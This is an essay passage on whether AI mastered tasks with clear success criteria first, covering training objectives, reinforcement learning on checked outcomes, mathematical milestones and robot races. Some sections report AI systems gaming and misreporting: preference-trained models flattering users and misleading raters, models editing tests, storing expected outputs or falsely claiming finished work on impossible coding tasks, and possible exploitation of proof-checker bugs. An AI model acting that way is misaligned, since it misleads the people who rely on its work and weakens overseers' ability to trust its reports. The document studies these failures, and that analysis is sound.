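ChatGPT had to meet a much lower standard than the mathematics milestone it is usually compared with. It only had to satisfy ordinary users, while the International Mathematical Olympiad is designed to test the world's best school pupils. Systems from OpenAI and DeepMind first reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in the summer of 2025, well after ChatGPT's release.

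A lower standard for mathematics is the performance of an educated adult with no special talent. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school competitions. They reported that a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and that a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Minerva, a Google language model, scored 50% in June 2022. By the lower standard, competition mathematics had therefore fallen five months before ChatGPT appeared.

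| Standard | Conversation | Competition mathematics | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known landmark | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Conversation |
| Ordinary educated person | Controlled Turing tests, October 2023 to March 2025 | Minerva, June 2022 | Mathematics |
| Best people in the world | No agreed date | Putnam, December 2025 | Mathematics |

The result in the middle row is fragile because it compares Minerva with only one student and uses a 50% score that came from generating many solutions to each problem and submitting the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 34%, below the student. Using that score would probably move the mathematics date past the release of ChatGPT. If Goostman's contest counts, conversation came first by eight years.

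The bottom row favours mathematics partly because nobody can say who the best conversationalists are, which doesn't tell us when machines acquired either ability.

Automatic checks didn't produce the early lead in mathematics either. Minerva learned from scientific papers and web pages by predicting the next token, as chatbots did. Exact answers helped only after training, when a program could pick the number that came up most often across Minerva's attempts at a problem, which it can't do with replies in a conversation.

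### An exact score for a fuzzy ability

A defender of the common view can answer that machines did have a check when they learned conversation. Conversation itself is hard to score, but the machines learned it through a substitute objective, predicting text, which can be scored exactly and automatically. Everyone agrees which token came next, a computer can score millions of predictions at once in a moment, and the score reflects how close each prediction was. Text prediction therefore has four of Wei's five properties and all three of Karpathy's.

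The most general form of the idea is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the varied methods of modern AI mostly make use of what comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. The equivalence is exact and follows from a result in Claude Shannon's information theory, which *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) sets out. The best possible code for a text uses −log₂ p bits on average, where p is the text's true probability. A code built from a model's predictions uses −log₂ of the probability the model assigned, so "chocolate" in the earlier example takes 6.6 bits at 1% and 4.6 bits at 4%. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed file, and neither depends on anyone's judgment.

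This describes the training correctly, but it supports the claim that tasks with clear success criteria fell first only by changing what counts as clear. The original claim is about the criteria of the tasks themselves. If a task also counts as clear whenever some exact score can train a system to do it, then every task a neural network has learned counts, and no milestone could be a counterexample. This is because the training always needs a number to reduce. For a robot that learns to copy a person's movements, that number is the distance between its joint angles and the demonstrated ones.

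Prediction loss, the substitute for a check on the answer, doesn't explain the order in which language milestones fell. A model is trained with the same loss on proofs, jokes, chess commentary and history essays, and that loss is equally exact for each, yet some fell years before others. The loss doesn't explain the timing either. In 1951 Shannon measured how well people predict the next letter of English, so the score existed seven decades before ChatGPT.

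A more careful version is more useful because evidence could prove it wrong. A model trained by imitation should master a task early if people have left plentiful records of the performance itself, and if a lower loss on those records goes with doing the task better. A transcript contains the whole conversation, but a published paper leaves out most of the abandoned ideas, and a film of somebody folding a shirt doesn't record the forces in their fingers. This version correctly places conversation and school essays among the early milestones. But its conditions are about data, so a forecaster could apply it without asking whether the task has a clear success criterion.

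The amount of text available also doesn't easily explain the case of novels. People have written millions of them, and every word is on the page, yet researchers in 2016 expected AI to take 30 years to write a bestseller, and there is still no agreed date for that milestone. One reason may be that getting the plot right barely changes the training loss. In a detective story of 130,000 tokens, the murderer's name might appear as a surprise only once, near the end. A model that uses the clues to predict the name with certainty, instead of giving it 1%, lowers the loss on that token by 4.6 and the average loss by about 0.00004. Making every token in the book 1% more probable (from 20% to 20.2%, say) lowers the average loss by 0.01, nearly 300 times as much. Training on prediction therefore rewards fluent sentences long before it rewards a plot that holds together, and a short conversation has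 much less plot to keep consistent.

### Anchored to people, and to what pleases them

The loss is lowest when the model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose people get the sum in Turing's sample exchange, 34957 plus 70764, wrong one time in ten, always with the same wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33 on this sum. A model that gives it 99% is better at arithmetic but has a higher average loss, 0.47, because its loss is very large whenever the writer made the mistake.

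Learning from human text tends to pull a model towards human performance, but doesn't strictly limit it to that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. His example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factorise. A model can also draw on more writers than any person has read, and Minerva gained 16 points by choosing the most common of its own answers. Still, for most of the text, a model is rewarded for sounding like the authors, and it has little to imitate for work that nobody has done well.

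Preference training makes a language model less limited by the quality of human writing, since raters can recognise a better answer than they could write. But nobody can write an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, so the reward model scores replies by what raters tend to like. With enough optimisation, the language model learns to produce replies that score well for reasons other than quality.

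Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A chess program can keep training because the rules always determine who won, but preference training has to stop early or keep collecting new judgements.

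The failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Flattery is easy to notice once people look for it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a worse case, in which raters had only a few minutes to judge computer programs or answers about long passages. After preference training, the models were no better at the tasks, but raters accepted their wrong answers more often, by 18 percentage points for the programs and 24 for the passages. Preference training worked for conversation, where readers can usually recognize a good reply at once, but it taught models to mislead people when the work was hard to grade.

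### The 2026 dispute over prediction loss

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models before their later training, measured on the company's own source code, which the models had not seen. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the figures with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them: fluent conversation for GPT-3.5, at about 0.99; usable step-by-step reasoning for GPT-4, at about 0.91; and breakthroughs on open mathematical problems for a recent model, at about 0.76. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

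Pachocki uses the substitute objective as a measure of capability. He argues that benchmarks soon become too easy, while the loss has stayed on one scale for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants laboratories to promise not to pass agreed limits, based on the loss and other measurements, until they understand their models better and can monitor them. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for agreed limits of this kind, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

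The scale ranks models, but people match abilities to scores only afterwards, which seriously limits its use for forecasting milestones. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A forecaster in 2020 who knew every future loss figure would still not have known that AI would hold conversations before it solved open problems in mathematics.

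Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage of learning from text. But he objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pachocki concedes this, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability but leaves the loss unchanged.

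Models with similar losses can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Their losses are about equal, but GPT-4o scores 127 for overall capability and o3 scores 149. A Chinese column by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, at 0.876 against about 0.90, but also a lower capability score, 137, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first. Lorica also reports Kaplan's worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

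In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the share of progress not explained by loss across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on a combined benchmark index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall gained 13.3. About 52% of the pace of progress was therefore independent of loss, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which answers one complaint about OpenAI's figures. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading closed models. He also notes that loss can be only loosely tied to ability, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could have any level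 of ability.

How much the loss explains also depends on the period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a group that measures AI abilities. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But the slow decline before February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that better prediction drove all the progress. As the blog Don't Worry About the Vase observes, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the prediction stage. During those years,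 AI went from solving school competition problems to achieving top scores on the Putnam.

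## Mathematics and programming: training on checked outcomes

The progress that prediction loss doesn't measure came largely from reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wei's law is about this kind of training, and laboratories have used it most in mathematics and programming, so the common view is most likely to hold in these two fields.

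### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced one of the best-known versions, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group, using a formula that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes as

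Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely.

If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If seven were right, each right answer would have an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one would have −2.65. A rare success or a rare mistake therefore changes the model most.

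Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. This method gets that estimate from the model's other attempts at the same problem, so it usually needs far more answers per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

The algorithm also limits how far one group of answers can change the model. For each token, it calculates r, the new probability divided by the old one, and adjusts the model to increase r × A. It stops giving credit once r leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% adds no credit in that round.

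Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer contains a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, training reinforces every line, including the mistake. Over many thousands of problems, useful habits appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and most of the accidental reinforcement cancels out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained this way learned to write increasingly long chains of reasoning, although nobody had shown it how to reason and the check covered only the final answer and its format.

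### Answer keys, tests and proofs

For mathematics, DeepSeek compared the model's final answer with an answer key. The model had to put its answer in a box so that a simple rule could find it. This check takes little compute, but it also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning or guessing. A blind guess succeeds once in a thousand tries on the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but once in four on a multiple-choice test with four options. An answer key also can't be used to grade a proof.

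The usual check for programming is unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Passing them shows only that the code works on those inputs. For example, a function meant to sort any list could pass three tests by returning three stored answers.

A formal proof leaves much less room for error. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

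People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A reader who knows Lean notices this quickly, but errors are harder to spot in a statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, which takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

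### Why a language model had to come first

Mathematics has long had clear success criteria. Exams have always had answer keys, and programs have been able to check proofs since the late 1960s. Machines still took another half century to become good at mathematics, because researchers lacked a system whose attempts were sometimes right. AI systems did not reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad until more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

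If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is one half, 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and less than 0.1% when p is one in ten thousand. An untrained network that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write one particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so even a perfect checker would be useless for training it.

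Beginners at NetHack have the same problem of too few early successes to learn from. Self-play avoids this in Go because the student faces an opponent as weak as itself and wins some of the games. Proving a theorem involves no such opponent, so systems learning mathematics needed another source of early successes, which they got by training on text written by people.

Results from programming show how much the training text mattered. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave language models 164 short programming problems with unit tests. GPT-3, which had learned mostly from ordinary web text, solved none. Codex, a similar model with further training on public code, solved 29% at the first attempt and 70% with a hundred attempts at each problem. Learning from human code had made correct programs common enough for tests to identify some, and reinforcement learning could then make them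 the usual result.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the same dependence in DeepSeek's work. The company's purest experiment, R1-Zero, used no human examples of step-by-step reasoning, but it began with DeepSeek-V3, a language model already trained on a large amount of mathematics.

Some researchers concluded that training on checked outcomes only brings out what a language model can already do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. That conclusion fits the fairly small models they tested, but it is hard to extend to the research results of 2026, which no earlier model would plausibly have produced in a few hundred attempts.

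### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Best language models | About 7% on MATH |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50% on MATH |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (DeepMind) | Olympiad silver, 28 of 42 points |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | About 95% on MATH |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (DeepMind) and an OpenAI model | Olympiad gold, 35 of 42 points |
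| December 2025 | AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent | All 12 Putnam problems |
| May 2026 | OpenAI model | Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | Anthropic model | Machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| September 2026 | OpenAI agents | Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI models | More than 700 research results |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Riemann hypothesis |

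DeepMind's two Olympiad medals came from different kinds of system. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof searched for formal proofs. It took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind's score was one point short of gold. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. Human graders marked the proofs, and both systems scored exactly the minimum for gold.

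The date of the Putnam milestone depends on whether the machine gets extra time. According to Lean's news page, AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems during the competition. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, well below the best human score of 110, and the other four proofs came later.

AI systems progressed similarly in programming contests. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor by writing up to a million programs per problem and discarding those that failed the example tests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams under contest rules, while the best human team solved 11.

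Research problems, unlike contest problems, have no answer key. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a question of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In early September an Anthropic model wrote out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the new part was the formal proof. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it finished a list of 100 theorems that people had been formalizing for twenty years.

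Four days later OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, by showing that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can blow up under a suitable force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI set out its results fully in Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after four checks:

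1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

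Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran the checks himself on all 175,187 files, and that they also confirmed the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. On 25 November, colleagues of Alpöge posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which also passed.

People do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The second version is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen intermediate claims unproved in that language. In March, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The part of the milestone with a clear success criterion was met in November 2026,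 but whether the solution meets Tao's description is still an open question, and it is a matter of judgement that no checker can settle.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters repeatedly expected these results later than they came. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score in each of the following years. Minerva's 50% was far above the forecast for June 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, both the experienced forecasters and the AI specialists thought AI was unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025.

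Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, so they recorded a bet on the same question. Both thought gold by 2025 was less likely than not, but Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave it the higher probability. How strongly a single result supports one forecaster over another depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the gold medal favoured Yudkowsky's view but was far from enough to settle the argument.

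The errors grew with the difficulty of the mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a forecast for the Putnam that was 26 years too late. Those surveyed in 2023 expected a problem as hard as the Millennium problems to be solved in 27 years, and it took three. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One such event does not discredit the forecasters, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But all these errors are in the same direction, which is good evidence that people underestimated progress in mathematics as a whole.

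Some public forecasts about AI instead expected too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, had resolved five by September. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025 was correct. The four misses predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The compiler chose predictions that had attracted attention, so the ratio of hits to misses means little. Still, one of the misses is about programming, which has good automatic checks. The share of the world's code that AI writes depends on its ability, but also on how quickly employers and habits change, which unit tests don't affect.

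### Does checking explain the speed?

The clearest evidence for Wei's law comes from one model's scores before and after training on checked outcomes. R1-Zero started from a pretrained language model and trained only on rule-based rewards, and its AIME score rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The training used no new human solutions, so more human data cannot explain the gain. This supports the rate claim for the period after about 2024.

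The same law explains much less of the earlier progress. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% to 50% in the 15 months to June 2022 without any reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, then took another 27 months to reach 95%. The last points on any test are the hardest, so the slower rise in scores doesn't necessarily mean that underlying progress slowed. But MATH had the same answer key throughout, so the key alone can't explain the change in pace.

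Mathematics also allows a comparison between two ways of doing one task. A proof in Lean is far easier to check than a proof in prose, so if ease of training were proportional to verifiability, systems that write Lean should have stayed well ahead. They were ahead in 2024, but in 2025 systems of both kinds reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems wrote prose, while Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems in Lean. After OpenAI's release of October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judged that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally", and most of the papers in that release had no Lean code. A defender of the law can reply that the prose systems probably practised on problems with checkable answers and carried the skill over. That is reasonable,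 but it means dropping the idea that a task's own verifiability sets its pace, because an ability trained where checks are good can spread to tasks where they are poor.

Abundant data is the main rival explanation. The internet is full of worked mathematics and code, and Minerva and Codex owed their success to it. But people have written very little Lean. Williams thinks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code humans have ever written. AI became fluent in Lean anyway, which suggests that an automatic check can make up for many of the missing human examples once a model knows mathematics from other sources.

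Spending also affects which milestones fall first. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. The estimated cost was at least $10 million, ten times the prize. No comparable effort went into Angry Birds. But heavy spending is partly a result of good checks. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject. A laboratory can run 10,000 agents without experts to read their output only if a program can recognise a success. If the question had required human judgement, the same budget would have produced more text than anyone could assess.

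Two broader studies fit the law but test it only weakly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measured how much a system gains by rejecting answers that a second language model marks as wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 35 points. Across 37 models, the gains were consistently larger for a group of mathematical and logical tasks than for factual and commonsense questions. However, all nine sets of questions had known answers, so the study didn't cover tasks without clear success criteria.

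Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted new papers on a large preprint server. Mathematics had 33.5% more papers in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and 11.9% more than they would expect from the growth of other fields. From 2022 to 2025, the difference between the actual and expected numbers never exceeded 2% in either direction. They link the jump partly to the ease of checking mathematical work. But the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality, and the timing would fit equally well if models had become good enough at mathematics that year.

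Across these comparisons, a check seems to multiply an ability that a model already has to some degree. Data from people first raises the model's chance of success from near zero, and a quick, accurate check then lets a laboratory use computing power to improve it further. Wei's phrase "possible to solve" includes the first requirement without stating it. A forecaster who ignored that requirement would have expected AI to succeed at mathematics as early as 1970. Looking only at current success rates leads to the opposite error, because they can rise surprisingly fast once they are no longer near zero.

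### Weak tests and impossible tasks

The training rewards whatever passes the check, which may not solve the problem if the check is weak. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own measurements on coding tasks designed to have no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In 29% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished the task. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat on ordinary work, though Bowkis and colleagues think such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

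The advantage formula shows why training on hard tasks can reinforce cheating. Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model, and seven of its eight attempts fail without cheating. The eighth passes by editing the tests or storing the expected outputs. Its advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, so training reinforces the cheating more strongly than it would reinforce an honest solution to an easier problem. A laboratory that wants to push its models to the limit of their ability has to train on the tasks where this is most likely.

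Proof checkers can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found with AI's help in the small core program that decides whether Lean accepts a proof. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. He wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound, and it accepted the Riemann proof. Most unit tests have no equivalent guarantee, because nobody has written down in full what the software should do.

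The other failure, when no attempt succeeds, kept mathematics out of reach for so long. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* that generating more answers then wastes computing power, because the model keeps starting from the same wrong assumption. They steer the first steps of an answer with a list of expert criteria or a hint, which someone must still know enough to write. They report gains of up to 26.5% on difficult medical questions with eight guided attempts instead of 32 independent ones.

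AlphaProof dealt with the problem differently at the 2024 Olympiad by generating variations of each contest problem, proving the ones it could, and training on those proofs until it could prove the original. Programmers can also give partial credit, such as 0.7 for code that passes seven of ten tests, but Lean gives none for an unfinished proof. As in NetHack, a clear success criterion doesn't necessarily provide useful feedback for training.

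### Rubrics and model judges

Essays, stories and advice can't be checked against answer keys or tests. In a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek rewarded responses to such requests using networks that had learned people's preferences. It did not use those networks for mathematics and code because it had found that a model learns to exploit them during long training.

A newer approach replaces the single learned score with a rubric, a checklist of what makes an answer good, and has a language model judge each answer against it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write short fiction against a fixed rubric kept earning higher scores from the judge, almost to the maximum, but its stories stopped getting better within a few hundred training steps. Even training on a single sensible criterion, such as a coherent plot, improved the stories overall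 for only about 100 steps. After that, the model kept improving on that criterion while the stories got worse.

The remedy has two parts. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the stories in a group of eight two at a time instead of scoring each one separately. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. The average reward is then always one half, so a story that beats five of the seven has an advantage of 5/7 − 1/2 = 0.21. The model therefore always has something to learn from, even if all eight stories are poor. Second, training adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half of the total weight, so that the criteria change before the model has learned to exploit them.

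Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's work to the original's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the score improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% with a fixed rubric. The two tasks differed in a way relevant to Wei's law, because health criteria are often close to matters of fact, such as whether the answer lists a treatment's side effects. Having the judge give ordinary marks instead of comparing answers hurt results only slightly for health advice, but cut the win rate on one fiction benchmark by 18 points.

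The improvement is real but modest. The main model had 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and its 70.5% win rate was against the same model before training. Training raised its win rate against an untrained model twice its size from 12% to 40%, so it still lost more often than it won. The result also depends on the judge and on the order of the criteria. When Claude Opus 4.5 marked the stories against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly below the original (40.0 against 40.8), although the same judge preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons. On another measure, the win rate ranged from 51% to 72% across three orderings of the same criteria.

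The method also assumes that a model can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models choose the best of several of their own stories. The assumption held, and choosing helped the larger model more. But they scored the choices with another language model, GPT-5.2, rather than an answer key. Expert readers of fiction agree only moderately, so past a certain point it is unclear whether a higher score means a better story or a closer match to one model's preferences.

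## Physical and visual tasks with clear outcomes that came late

The 2016 survey included three physical tasks whose success anyone can judge by looking: folding a shirt, building a Lego model to match the picture on the box, and running to a finish line. AI had done none of them by February 2023, when it could already give good answers to open-ended questions. Language models could also write a passable story, which has no exact check, years before any robot could fold a shirt as fast as a shop assistant. These cases are the most direct evidence that a clear success criterion is not enough for AI to reach a milestone early.

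### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot running his vision program, had taken about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

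His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Large parts of the human brain therefore do this work very well without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it feels hard because we are poorly equipped for it, even though it may need little computation. On this view, how hard a task feels to a person is a bad guide to how hard it is for a machine.

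By his rough estimate, imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second, the work of ten thousand Cray supercomputers of the time. He also estimated that by around 1990 an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement. *The Universal Robot*, his 1991 essay, describes how this difference surprised the researchers who first attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

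Moravec's argument doesn't depend on how success is judged. Whether a robot has picked up a block is as clear as who won a game of draughts. His argument is therefore a rival to the common view, but it is hard to test. Folding laundry and driving are recent activities in evolutionary terms, so a forecaster has to decide how much each depends on older abilities, and can easily do so after seeing the result. People who cite the paradox also tend to choose tasks that fit it and leave out those that don't, such as multiplying two small numbers, which is easy for both people and machines.

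### Robot races

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The robot averaged just under 12 minutes for every five kilometres, faster than anyone has run a standalone five-kilometre race. It has in effect met the survey's five-kilometre milestone, within a few months of the ten years researchers forecast in 2016. Counting it raises the number of tasks with clear criteria that AI has achieved from 7 to 8 of 23, still a lower share than the 5 of 9 for fuzzy tasks.

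The robot was in the group that steered without remote control, but it had some help. The rules allowed people to intervene in four kinds of situation, and staff followed in vehicles in case a battery ran low or overheated. Only about 40% of the robots in the race could run without remote control. Still, China Today reports that a year earlier most robots needed an operator's guidance for the whole race, and that only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours.

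Sprinting improved just as fast. The winning time for 400 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games fell from 88.03 seconds in 2025 to 38.15 in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). The human record is 43.03. A race has a clear criterion partly because nothing after the finish counts. In the 100 metres, a robot ran 8.64 seconds against Usain Bolt's 9.58, but the finalists collapsed one by one after the line, and helpers carried some away on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026).

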